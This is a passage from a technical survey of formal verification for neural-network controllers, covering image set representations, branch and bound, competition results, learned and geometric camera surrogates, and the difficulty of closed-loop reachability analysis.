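The generator is 1 at that pixel and 0 everywhere else. Convolution maps an ImageStar exactly to another ImageStar. The filter runs once over the anchor and once, without its bias, over each generator. Average pooling and dense layers work the same way.

ReLUs and max pooling are harder, because they involve a choice. In the example, the variable pixel has the value 4 + a, and the next largest pixel in its 2 by 2 block is 3. Max pooling therefore gives 4 + a if a is at least -1, and 3 otherwise. The exact method splits the set at a = -1 and continues with two ImageStars. The number of sets can grow quickly. If max pooling reduced the four maps of 48 by 48 numbers to 24 by 24, each of the 2,304 results could come from any of four inputs, so the worst case would be 4²³⁰⁴ sets.

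The approximate method keeps a single set and adds a new variable b for the uncertain maximum, with the constraints b ≥ 4 + a, b ≥ 3 and b ≤ 6. This includes some impossible images, such as one with a = -2 and b = 6, when the true maximum is 3. For the second ReLU of the running example, the same method adds a variable b with b ≥ 0, b ≥ x and b ≤ (x + 1)/2. These constraints describe a triangle. Since y = x + 1 - b, they put y between 0 and 1, which is its exact range. A star set can keep both lower bounds on b, which avoids having to choose a slope, but finding the range of y then requires solving linear programs. Tran and colleagues estimated that computing the exact range of every number in one large layer would take about 10 hours, so their tool first makes quick estimates and solves linear programs only where necessary.

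### Splitting into cases

Exact methods settle the cases that loose bounds leave open. One of them, mixed-integer programming, writes each ReLU's choice into the equations. For a ReLU with input t and output r, the constraints are

    t = r - s,   r ≥ 0,   s ≥ 0
    r ≤ M(1 - z),   s ≤ Mz,   z = 0 or 1

M is any upper bound on the size of t. If z = 0, then s must be 0 and r equals t, so the ReLU is active. If z = 1, then r must be 0, so the ReLU is inactive. A solver looks for the values that give the largest output. For the running example, both choices of z give a maximum of 1, which is the exact answer. If z is allowed to be a fraction, these constraints describe the same triangle as the star set. The solver can therefore start with that approximation and then force each z to 0 or 1, one at a time.

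Branch and bound combines splitting with the bounds that are quick to compute. It bounds the output over the whole of X, and if this does not prove the requirement, it divides the problem in two and bounds each part. It drops a part once the bounds prove it safe, and stops when no parts remain or it finds a counterexample. It can split the input ranges when there are only a few inputs, but for an image it usually splits on an undecided ReLU, which is then active in one part and inactive in the other. The method is complete for ReLU networks, because in the worst case it continues until no ReLU is undecided.

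With tighter bounds, we need much less splitting. Suppose we want to prove that y in the running example never exceeds 1.1. Interval bounds on a piece of width h to the right of zero give an upper limit of 1 + h, so we have to cut the range from 0 to 1 into ten pieces. With linear bounds, one cut at zero is enough, because it fixes the state of the second ReLU and makes the bounds on both halves exact.

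The Reluplex algorithm, by Katz, Barrett and their co-authors, extends the standard method for linear programs and splits a ReLU into active and inactive cases only when it has to. They tested it on 45 networks for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 ReLUs but only five inputs, such as the speed and course of the aircraft. The calculations took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 problems about these networks within 116 seconds each, many of them in about two seconds. Some of the speedup comes from faster computers, but most of the best tools also now use branch and bound with linear bounds on graphics processors.

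The methods are still improving. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a new step in α,β-CROWN, the tool that won that year. The step discards the portions of a part that the bounds have already proved safe and tightens the bounds on the rest. It more than halved the running time on one group of control problems.

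### What the tools have proved about CNNs

In 2020, Tran and colleagues used ImageStars to prove local robustness for VGG16 and VGG19, two large CNNs that classify photographs. Their input sets were small and came from known attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to make a network give a wrong answer. In their experiments, ImageStars were faster than two older methods, DeepZ and DeepPoly, and gave tighter results.

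Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part. The table gives its results for the networks most relevant to camera-based control, with averages where the time limits varied or the organizers gave only a total.

| Network | What can vary | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 138 million parameters | from one pixel to all 150,528 values | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
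| Image classifier, 3.6 million parameters | every pixel, slightly | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small object detector (YOLO) | every pixel, slightly | 5 min | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Indoor object classifiers | camera position or angle | 3.5 min | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with weights of +1 and -1 | every pixel, by 1 to 15 levels | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Taxi controller behind an image generator | 4 numbers | 15 min | 59 | 1 | 0 |
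| Distance estimator behind an image generator | 5 numbers | 17 min | 8 | 12 | 1 |

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN handled the competition's largest image classifier without difficulty but proved nothing about traffic-sign networks with at most 1.8 million parameters. It found real counterexamples in 36 of the 45 traffic-sign cases, so most of those results are not failures of verification. The test for the 3.6-million-parameter classifier excluded every image that CROWN could verify without splitting, so its results show how the tool performs on difficult cases, not what share of ordinary images it can verify.

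The size and shape of the input set matter at least as much. The taxi controller, joined to the image generator of Katz, Corso and colleagues, has only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the image. A tool can therefore cut their ranges into small pieces, and nine tools settled all 60 problems about it. In the indoor test, the camera moves by distances such as 0.01 millimetres or turns by angles such as 0.00025 degrees. Proofs for such small movements cover very little of the motion of a vehicle travelling at 5 metres per second.

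Branch and bound accounts for much of the progress. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic competition entry, searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties to the winner's 1,982. The competition also includes networks that a program has rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided ReLUs. The rewritten networks are harder to verify, so difficulty depends on how a network computes its function as well as on which function it computes.

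A sound method can still give a wrong answer if the program implementing it has errors. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Even so, the fourth-place tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 wrong answers or invalid counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems about small attention-based networks, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. That may be a real advance, but the designers of those problems had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Rounding is another source of error, because the proofs usually assume exact arithmetic and computers round every result. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

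Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 problems, and gave no wrong answers in the main part. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

### Landmarks on a parked aircraft

Most of the competition's image networks are classifiers, but a controller usually needs a position. In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) verified a CNN that finds 23 landmarks on a parked aircraft. A geometric calculation uses these to find the aircraft's position relative to the camera. The network has about 657,000 parameters and takes a 64 by 64 pixel colour image as input. For each landmark it produces a grid of scores, and the highest score marks the landmark's position.

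Each input set contains a photograph, one to four copies of it that each have an object such as a person or vehicle pasted in, and every blend of these images. An image consists of 12,288 numbers, but the set has at most four dimensions, which makes the problem far easier. The blends are cross-fades, so the set includes a half-transparent vehicle but not the same vehicle moved a metre to the left.

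The verifier first uses bound propagation to compute an over-approximation of the set of score grids the network could produce. It then uses a mixed-integer program to search this set for grids whose highest scores lie too far from the true landmarks. If there are none, the network is robust on the whole input set. If there are some, the result is "unknown", because the over-approximation may include grids the network cannot produce.

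The loosest tolerance allowed errors of 10 degrees in angle, 4 metres in two directions and 20 metres in the third. With one added object that did not touch the aircraft, Luo and Liu's method verified 199 of 200 images, while an earlier method that checked each landmark separately verified 95. At a tenth of this tolerance (1 degree, 0.4 metres and 2 metres), Luo and Liu's method verified only 10 of 97 images. Random tests of 100 images from each input set found no violation for 86 of the 97. The true number of robust cases is therefore between 10 and 86, and most of the gap probably comes from the over-approximation.

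Objects that covered part of the aircraft made verification harder. With four such objects, the method verified 52 per cent of cases at the loosest tolerance, although random tests found no violations. Average times ranged from 9 seconds to about 4 minutes per image on a server with eight graphics cards. Luo and Liu also tested brightness changes of up to 2 levels out of 255 and contrast changes of up to 1 per cent. The results were similar to those for objects beside the aircraft, but a passing cloud can change an image far more than these tests did. The proofs apply to the landmarks and not strictly to the aircraft's position, because a linear approximation converts the tolerance from one to the other.

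### Training a network to be verifiable

Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify instead of improving the verification tools. Certified training uses bound propagation, often with simple intervals, to compute an upper bound on the error in a neighbourhood of each training image. It reduces this bound along with the error on the images themselves, so the network learns weights that keep the propagated bounds narrow.

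Certified training lowers accuracy, at least for image classifiers. The 2026 competition used networks with certified training for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. CNNs trained only for accuracy commonly classify about 95 per cent of its test images correctly. A CNN trained to withstand changes of 2/255 in every pixel classified 83.5 per cent correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0 per cent were both correct and robust. For changes of 8/255, the figures for the same type of network were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

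Some proofs may be missing because of the tools' limits. A wider version of the network for changes of 2/255 was more accurate, at 85.4 per cent, but α,β-CROWN proved robustness for only 60.3 per cent of the images. It ran out of time on another 14.3 per cent, even with 1,000 seconds for each. This lower score does not show that the wider network is less robust. If the network were robust on all of the images that timed out, it would reach 74.6 per cent, slightly more than the 72.6 per cent that the narrower one could reach in the same way.

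These figures come from classifiers, and the loss of accuracy may be different for a network that estimates a position or computes a steering command. Any loss there would mean larger errors in ordinary operation. Because the controller uses the network's output at every step, those errors could cancel some of the benefit of an easier proof.

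## How can a proof cover the images a camera will produce?

Every tool for bounding a network's output needs a set X of possible inputs. If a controller reads ordinary sensors, X is a range for each measurement. If it reads camera images, X has to contain every image the camera could produce in a given range of states, and nobody has a mathematical definition of that set.

The safety constraint is easy to write down because the aircraft stays on the runway as long as p lies between -10 and 10. The images that the controller might receive 3 metres from the centre line are harder to define. An engineer would have to specify all images "that look like a runway" from there, as Katz and colleagues put it in their study of the taxiing aircraft. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2020) describe the same difficulty for a car that uses a camera to decide when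 to brake. Proving that the car's network recognizes what is ahead would require a formal definition of each type of road user, which they consider extremely difficult, if not impossible.

An engineer could avoid defining which images the camera can produce by letting X contain every possible image. This would be sound, but in an example from Seshia and colleagues, the camera has 1,000 by 600 colour pixels, so the number of possible images has more than 4.3 million digits, and almost none of those images shows a road. In such an analysis, an aircraft 3 metres left of the centre line could receive the image that belongs 3 metres to the right and steer off the runway, so every controller would fail. Seshia and colleagues warn that such loose descriptions of the surroundings produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless.

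### Why pixel noise does not describe a camera

Local robustness uses a much smaller set, a neighbourhood of one known image. Suppose the painted centre line has a brightness of 0.9 and the tarmac 0.4, and a cloud darkens the whole picture by 0.3. The neighbourhood needs ε = 0.3 to include the darker image. The line may then have any brightness from 0.6 to 1, and the tarmac any from 0.1 to 0.7, so the set also includes an image in which every pixel is 0.65, with no line for a network to steer by. Reducing ε to 2/255 excludes both the blank image and the darkened one.

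Shadows, skid marks and the aircraft's own movement cause the same problem, because they change some pixels a lot and the rest hardly at all. When the aircraft's movement shifts the line to the next column of pixels, some pixels change from 0.4 to 0.9, far outside any neighbourhood that an engineer could realistically verify. Proofs that cover only the neighbourhoods of separate images therefore leave gaps between those neighbourhoods.

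Even without gaps, robustness would not be enough to prove the system safe. A network that always estimates that the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead passes every test of local robustness, because its output never changes, but an aircraft that relied on it would roll off the runway.

The alternative is to describe images by what causes them. A camera surrogate is a function that computes an image from the state and takes the camera's place in the loop equation:

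    next state = f(state, C(surrogate(state, z)))

The latent variables z, which some surrogates omit, are extra inputs that represent variation the state does not explain, such as lighting. The engineer now has to give ranges only for the state and z, which for the taxiing aircraft means four numbers instead of 128 pixels. If the surrogate is itself a ReLU network, it and the controller form one longer network that existing tools can analyse. Someone still has to show that the surrogate produces the images the real camera would.

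### Cameras built from geometry

In an ideal pinhole camera, a point at sideways distance X and depth Z appears in the image at lX/Z, where l is the focal length. Anyone who knows the position and colour of everything in view can therefore calculate the image.

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) turns this formula into a ReLU network for an aircraft that is about to land. It models the runway as two line segments, its left and right edges, and the image as a grid of 16 by 16 pixels, each black or white. A ReLU network computes only piecewise linear functions, so it can't divide by Z exactly. The paper therefore describes the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway's edges appear in the image, instead of by altitude, distance and pitch. The division then happens in the change of coordinates, outside the network.

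What remains is a test for each pixel, which is white if a runway edge crosses one of its four sides. Two line segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other, so the network has to compare the signs of weighted sums. It can do this with ReLUs alone:

    a and b have the same sign if |a + b| - |a| - |b| = 0
    |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(-a)

All the weights follow from geometry, so no training is necessary. The construction needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway edge, or about 35,000 for the whole image, which shows only two lines. That is four times as many as in the braking network of Cai and colleagues.

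Santa Cruz and Shoukry joined this network to a small, fully connected controller that sets how fast the aircraft's pitch changes, and divided the state space into 4,096 cells. They first calculated how far the command could vary within a cell without letting the aircraft enter a given unsafe region in the next 20 steps. A verification tool then confirmed that the controller stayed within this limit. This took an average of 76 seconds per cell, which would be about 86 hours for all of them. Twenty steps are only two seconds of flight. Santa Cruz and Shoukry note that their model does not account for noise in the image and that more pixels make the analysis slower.

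A proof can cover more detailed scenes if a computer holds a complete three-dimensional model of them. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues analyse a drone that uses a CNN and a camera with 49 by 49 pixels to follow a road past tree-like obstacles. Every object in the scene consists of coloured triangles, as in a computer game. In their model of the camera, the image depends only on which pixel each corner of each triangle falls into, so the image stays the same if the drone moves so little that no corner changes pixel. They call a set of positions with identical images an image-invariant region.

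These regions are small. Given the camera's dimensions, a corner 10 metres ahead moves into the next pixel when the drone moves about 15 centimetres sideways. With 100 corners at that distance, one of them changes pixel every 1.5 millimetres the drone moves, on average.

Within a region, however, the network receives a single image and gives a single command to go left, straight on or right. Running the network once shows what it does there, so its size hardly matters. The program moves each region according to the command, splits the result into new invariant regions, and continues until the drone has reached its target or hit something. The method is sound, and it is also complete because the drone can reach every position in these regions, so any collision the analysis finds could happen in the scene.

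The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The basic program proved safety in two scenes with fewer than 40 edges, for a starting cube with 1-centimetre sides about 10 metres before the target. It reached its 30-minute limit in every safe scene with more edges. A second version groups regions that have the same command, moves them together, and then checks whether any collision it finds is real. It settled scenes with up to 786 edges, although in the largest one it completed a safety proof only after the researchers shrank the starting region to a quarter of a cubic centimetre.

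Another variant searches for collisions instead of proofs. In seven scenes where collisions were rare, it found between 1 and 12 collisions in half an hour, while a search by simulation found none.

Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, extended the approach to larger scenes. An interval image stores a range of colours for each pixel, so one such image can cover every image the camera could produce from anywhere in a region. α,β-CROWN then computes which commands the network could give. If the analysis finds a possible collision, the program divides the region and repeats the analysis on each part. In a scene of buildings with 5,187 edges, the older program spent more than nine hours on 22 invariant regions, while the new one finished the whole proof in 48 minutes. The largest scenes, made from map data of London,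 have up to 95,850 edges, and the slowest proof took 82 hours.

In several of the simple scenes, the colour ranges were narrow enough to leave only one possible command in each region. In one of the London scenes, they excluded no commands in any of the 403 regions. The analysis therefore allowed the drone to go left, straight on or right at every step, and found no collision. This is a valid proof of safety, but it would hold for any network. On five longer routes of 25.5 metres, the program had produced no result after 20 hours.

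Both programs assume a scene where nothing moves, a camera that always faces the same way, and a complete list of triangles with fixed colours. Rain or a low sun would change the colours, and a parked van would add triangles. The second study tests a robot that follows a yellow line in a warehouse, which comes closer to these assumptions than a public road.

### Learning the images from examples

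An engineer without a complete model of the scene can train a surrogate on recorded images. Katz and colleagues did this for the taxiing aircraft. They placed it in 10,000 random states on a 200-metre stretch of the simulated runway and reduced each view to the 8 by 16 pixels that the controller uses. They then trained a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of networks, on these images. The generator computes an image from the state and the latent variables, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and adjusts the generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

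The generator has two latent variables, each between -1 and 1. It learns to use them in whatever way helps it match the variety of the real images, without anyone assigning them a meaning. They end up mainly representing the distance along the runway, which determines whether a dash of the centre line or a gap is in view.

Most verification tools at the time could not handle the convolutional generator, so the team trained a simpler ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to copy it. They also tried training such a network directly against the discriminator, but it produced only views between the dashes. This is a common failure, in which a generator covers only part of the variety in its training data. A proof based on that network would have left out every image with a dash in view, and the omission would not have been visible in the proof.

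The team joined the copied generator to the controller. For each cell in a grid of 128 by 128 cells of states, they used branch and bound to find the smallest and largest possible steering angle, for any permitted values of the latent variables. The law of motion then gives limits on the next state. For the position, these are

    p_min + v Δt sin θ_min   and   p_max + v Δt sin θ_max

and similar limits apply to the heading. The analysis assumes that the aircraft may enter any cell that overlaps the resulting rectangle.

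To prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, the program marks all cells beyond the runway's edges. It then marks every cell from which the aircraft might enter a marked one, and repeats this until nothing changes. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell never leaves the runway. The unmarked cells include every position on the runway, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. In the marked cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, and probably has no time to turn back.

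The second property is that the aircraft approaches the centre line. To check this, the program started from all positions on the runway with heading errors of up to 10 degrees and followed the reachable set forwards. The set shrank to a small region around the centre line and stopped changing after 16 seconds. It is then an invariant, so this guarantee has no time limit either.

Both guarantees depend on how well the generator reproduces the camera's images. It often produced images with visible flaws when a latent variable was close to -1 or 1, so the team restricted both latent variables to the range from -0.8 to 0.8 for the proof. They then measured what they call recall, the share of training images that the generator can match to within a chosen limit. A verification tool searched for the closest match to each training image. A difference of 1 could mean that one pixel changes from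 black to white, or that all 128 pixels change by about 0.09. The restriction had little effect on recall, and the generator that had lost the dashes had clearly lower recall than the one used in the proof.

However, recall does not extend the proof to a real image that is merely close to a generated one, because the controller may respond differently to the two. All the images also come from one stretch of one runway, and the team left other weather and other times of day to future work.

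### Separating the scene from its disturbances

A single generator has to learn both what a scene looks like and everything that can disturb the picture. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) divides this work between two models. The first computes an ideal image from the state and can be built from geometry or a simulator. The second, trained on data, adds the disturbance. Engineers can combine the same ideal image with different disturbances.

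The camera example is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to gather momentum on the opposite slope. The controller receives a greyscale image of 20 by 30 pixels and the car's true speed. One noise model changes the contrast, as the time of day would, and another adds blur, as high speed would. All the images are synthetic.

Waite and colleagues argue that comparing pixels is a poor way to judge such models, because how large a difference looks may not reflect its effect on the controller. They compared position estimates instead. In simulated test runs, estimates from modelled and actual images never differed by more than 0.09, or 5 per cent of the range of positions. They then proved that the car reaches the top from a range of starting points and for ranges of contrast, blur and both combined. Although the image was small, the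 proof consisted of 4,145 separate pieces, which took between 13 and 17 hours each on average.

The second example uses data from a physical model racing car, but the sensor is a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. Shiny surfaces deflect some beams, so a solid wall appears to have a hole in it. These errors come and go abruptly, so a continuous model would produce many in-between readings that never occur. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to predict which of 21 beams are lost. They suggest the same approach for camera glare, with the affected pixels set to white, but they did not test it.

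The largest classifier reproduced every recorded scan correctly, but the proof relies on a smaller one, which got 87 per cent right, because it was small enough for the verification tool. The researchers used all 115 recorded drives for training and had none left for an independent test, so they instead simulated the car with the noise model and counted crashes. One controller avoided crashing in 92 per cent of simulated runs and 90 per cent of real ones. Another avoided crashing in 29 per cent of simulated runs but crashed in every real one. For that controller, the model was milder than reality, so a safety proof based on it could miss real crashes.

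### A surrogate without latent variables

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove the latent variables in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. They argue that a latent variable has no physical meaning, so nobody can derive a narrow range for it and the analyst has to allow its whole training range. The resulting set of images is far larger than the set a camera would produce. Their surrogate, a "deterministic world model", computes exactly one image for each state.

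They tested it on four simulated systems: a braking car in the driving simulator CARLA, Mountain Car, a pendulum, and a cart that has to balance a pole. The images are grey and have 96 by 96 pixels, and each controller has two convolutional and two dense layers. To train the surrogate, they minimize the sum of two losses:

    loss = average of wᵢ (generated pixelᵢ - real pixelᵢ)²
           + λ (command from generated image - command from real image)²

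The first loss compares the images, giving some pixels more weight than others. To find the weights wᵢ, a program covers one small patch of the image at a time and records how much the controller's command changes. Pixels that affect the command get a high weight, and background gets a low one. The second loss compares the controller's commands.

The second loss was essential. For Mountain Car, a surrogate trained without it produced slightly more accurate images, but the average error in the command was 0.248 on a scale from -1 to 1, compared with 0.018 for the full version. Geng and colleagues normally set λ to 0.1. With λ = 100, the image error was 2.8 to 10.8 times as large as without the second loss, but the simulated runs still matched the real ones closely. They acknowledge that such a surrogate fits the controller and not the camera. It would be a poor basis for analysing any other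 controller, including a retrained version of the same one.

Measured against the simulators' own images, the new surrogate's image error was 3.2 to 16.6 times lower than that of a generative network with two latent variables, and its command error was 1.6 to 16.9 times lower. In three of the systems, runs with the surrogate deviated from the original runs by less than 1 per cent of the range of states. For the braking car, the deviation was 4.5 per cent, only slightly below the generative network's 5.3 per cent.

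The gain in tightness was larger. For each starting region, the analysis gives a range for the safety margin, which is how far a run stays from violating its requirement. With the same tool and starting regions, the new surrogate made this range 1.9 to 69 times narrower and the reachable sets 2 to 637 times smaller.

Part of this gain comes from having less image variation to cover. In the four simulators, the state largely determines the image, so the latent variables add variation that the camera's images do not have. On the runway, the image can show either a dash or a gap at the same position and heading. A surrogate that takes only those two numbers as input produces one image for both cases, so the proof would miss at least one of them. An engineer could add the distance travelled to the state, since it is a physical quantity with a known range, but lighting and dirt are harder to express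 this way. Geng and colleagues expect difficulties with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in light.

They also measured where the remaining looseness comes from. For each starting region, they compared the width of 4,096 simulated runs with the widths given by an analysis using a nearly exact range of commands and by the full analysis. If these three widths were 1, 1.5 and 3, the total excess would be 2, and the vision part (the surrogate and the controller together) would cause 1.5 of it, or 75 per cent. The vision part's average share ranged from 67 to 78 per cent across the four systems. Its share was 36 to 62 per cent for the smallest starting regions and 83 to 96 per cent for the largest, because a wide range of states produces a wide range of images.

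Smaller regions therefore help, but there is no time to divide everything finely, so the second half of the study presents a scheme for choosing the cuts. A region may be undecided because it contains both safe and unsafe starting states, so no single verdict could be right. A statistical model, fitted to 1,000 simulated runs, predicts where the boundary between them lies, and the program cuts across it. If the region doesn't appear to be mixed, the analysis is probably too loose. The program then tries cutting the region in half along each state variable in turn. For each cut, it simulates one run from the middle of each half and adds up the differences between the two runs' commands. It makes the cut with the largest sum. The simulations only guide the search, and every verdict comes from the sound analysis.

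Following whole runs matters because some variables affect the camera image only later. The strength of the car's brakes does not show in the current image, but it changes how close the obstacle looks a second later. An older rule based only on the current command never split along such variables, and it left 83 per cent of the braking car's starting states undecided.

The table gives the width of the safety margin's range, the vision part's share of the looseness, and the share of starting states without a verdict after a fixed computing time. The limit was 400 seconds for Mountain Car and the pendulum and 800 seconds for the other two systems. A verdict can be "safe" or "unsafe", so the last two columns show how much the analysis left undecided, not how often the controllers fail.

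| System | Width with latent variables | Width without | Looseness from vision | Undecided, halving every variable | Undecided, new scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 0.322 | 0.173 | 75% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Pendulum | 1.533 | 0.793 | 71% | 20.4% | 4.3% |
| Cart and pole | 0.963 | 0.014 | 67% | 21.9% | 8.2% |
| Braking car | 1.832 | 0.477 | 78% | 80.6% | 55.6% |

The braking car remains the hardest case, although its task is simple. It starts 6 to 8 metres from the obstacle at a little over 6 metres per second. The analysis covers two seconds, by the end of which the car must be within 3.5 metres of the obstacle without having hit it. For more than half of the starting states, the program could not determine whether the car meets these requirements.

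### From the surrogate to the real camera

All these guarantees apply to a loop in which a surrogate replaces the camera. How closely the surrogate resembles the camera is measured on a sample of images. For the braking car, the surrogate changes the command by 0.025 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the strongest brakes in the test, that alters the deceleration by about 0.25 metres per second squared. An analyst could widen the range of commands by 0.025 and extend the proof to the original images if that were the largest possible error, but it is an average, and the error on a single frame may be much larger. In the lidar study, the average error in the steering command was small, but the error in some scans equalled the full steering range of 30 degrees.

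Geng and colleagues propose, as future work, a statistical bound on how far the two loops can drift apart. Even that bound would connect their surrogate only to the simulator that supplied its images. On whether simulation results hold on the road, Habeeb and colleagues cite tests of an autonomous vehicle on a real track, where 62.5 per cent of the runs that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe and 93.3 per cent of those that were safe in simulation stayed safe.

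## Why does feedback make the analysis harder?

A camera surrogate supplies the images for a whole range of states at once, and bound propagation bounds the commands the network can compute from those images. Combining these bounds with the law of motion gives a set that contains every possible next state. In a closed loop, the analysis has to start its next step from that set. If the set is too large, the surrogate produces images for states the plant can never enter, which widens the range of possible commands and makes the following set larger still.

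### How a bound grows

Take a plant with one state variable and a controller that only multiplies:

    next x = x + u,   u = -0.5x

Substituting u gives next x = 0.5x, so x halves at every step. Suppose x starts anywhere between -1 and 1. An analysis that looks at the controller separately finds that u lies between -0.5 and 0.5, which is exactly right. It then adds the two ranges and concludes that the next x lies between -1.5 and 1.5. The upper limit would need x = 1 and u = 0.5 at the same moment, but the controller outputs 0.5 only when x is -1. Every further step multiplies the limit by 1.5 again:

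    step              0     1      2      3      4      5
    true limit        1   0.5   0.25   0.13   0.06   0.03
    computed limit    1   1.5   2.25   3.38   5.06   7.59

After five steps, the computed range is 243 times too wide, even though the bound on the controller is exact. Cutting the starting range into smaller pieces only delays the growth. A piece 0.2 wide should shrink to about 0.006 in five steps, but this analysis widens it to about 1.5.

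Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, avoid the problem by keeping the relation between state and command. Bound propagation encloses the network's output between two linear functions of its input. The researchers substitute these functions into the law of motion before finding the largest possible next state. Suppose the functions in the example are -0.5x - 0.1 and -0.5x + 0.1. The next x is then at most 0.5x + 0.1, and the upper bound on x falls from 1 to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.225. It never drops below 0.2, but it no longer grows, because each step halves the previous bound and adds only 0.1.

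How much this helps depends on the loop. A steering controller keeps guiding the aircraft back towards one line, so old errors shrink. A braking car doesn't have to stop at a particular point, so little reduces the uncertainty about its distance, and any uncertainty about its speed adds to that uncertainty until the car stops.

### Why no algorithm settles every loop

For a single pass through a ReLU network, an algorithm can always determine whether a given output is possible, though it may take exponential time. Schilling and Zimmermann proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that no algorithm can decide, for every feedback loop running with no time limit, whether the loop ever reaches a given set of states. Their plant only stores the network's output as its new state, so the difficulty does not come from complicated physics.

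The proof makes the loop behave like a two-counter machine, a simple computer with a program and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each line of the program adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 unless the counter is at zero, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. Yet no algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever reaches its last line.

Three numbers describe the machine at any moment: the current line p and the two counters. The network takes these numbers as input and outputs their values after one instruction. To do so, it has to recognize which line it is on, and a few ReLUs are enough for that. For example, with whole numbers

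    ReLU(p - k + 1) - 2 ReLU(p - k) + ReLU(p - k - 1)

is 1 if p equals k and 0 otherwise. The feedback then runs the program, one instruction per step. If the "unsafe" states are those on the last line, an algorithm that could decide safety could also decide whether the program finishes, which is impossible. A network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers is large enough for the proof.

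Schilling and Zimmermann also showed that when the plant's law of motion consists of linear pieces, a program can check whether the loop can reach an unsafe state in one step, then in two, and so on. The program will eventually find an unsafe run if one exists, but it may search forever if the loop is safe.

The theorem rules out a method that works for all loops, but particular loops can still have proofs that cover unlimited time. Katz and colleagues, for example, gave such a proof that the taxiing aircraft stays on the runway. Most tools instead analyze a limited time, and the faster their bounds grow, the fewer seconds they can cover.

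### Loops without a camera

Feedback makes the analysis hard even when the network receives the true state, as an annual comparison of tools shows. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and twelve control problems. None of the controllers has more than about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or twelve inputs. Cai and colleagues' braking network has about 8,400 ReLUs and receives 1,024 pixels, and its analysis must also include an image generator.

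The table lists some of the problems for which the report gives the network's size. The last column lists the tools that proved the requirement for the full set of starting states.

| Task | State variables | Hidden neurons | Control steps | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | all four tools, in at most 3.2 s |
| Car steering to a target | 4 | 500 | 50 | three tools, in 7 to 11 s |
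| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 128 | 30 | CORA in 7 min, CROWN-Reach in 2 min |
| Same robot, trained for robustness | 4 | 128 | 30 | all four tools, in 2 to 33 s |
| Drone climbing to a set height | 12 | 192 | 50 | CORA in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | none |

The number of neurons is a poor predictor of how hard the analysis will be. The two robot controllers are the same size, but CORA took about 180 times as long to analyze the one with ordinary training. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the spacecraft analysis to its safety constraint, a nonlinear limit on speed that depends on the distance to the other craft.

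Frequent control steps also make the analysis harder. In one problem, a network balances a pole on a cart and issues a command every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds take 500 steps. CORA could prove that the pole settles upright only after its developers shrank the range of each starting variable to 40 per cent of its original size, and no other tool proved it. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the many steps make the bounds looser.

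The tools have become much faster. In *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2019), Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues needed 305 seconds to verify a cruise controller with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, the size of the one in the table. They also warned that simply connecting a tool for networks to a tool for physical motion led to "severe overestimation errors". Network size has grown much less than tool speed. The networks in the 2019 collection had from eleven to a few hundred neurons.

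### Errors within a step and between steps

Cai and colleagues re-examined the taxiing proof, which used a learned image generator and a 128-by-128 grid of cells, to find out why it was loose. They distinguish two errors.

One-step error arises within a control step. The original analysis found the range of steering angles for a cell and combined the largest angle with the largest heading, even if the two never occur together, which is the same mistake as in the example with x and u. Multi-step error arises between steps because the analysis marks every cell that the set of next states touches and starts the next step from the whole of each marked cell, including the parts the aircraft cannot reach.

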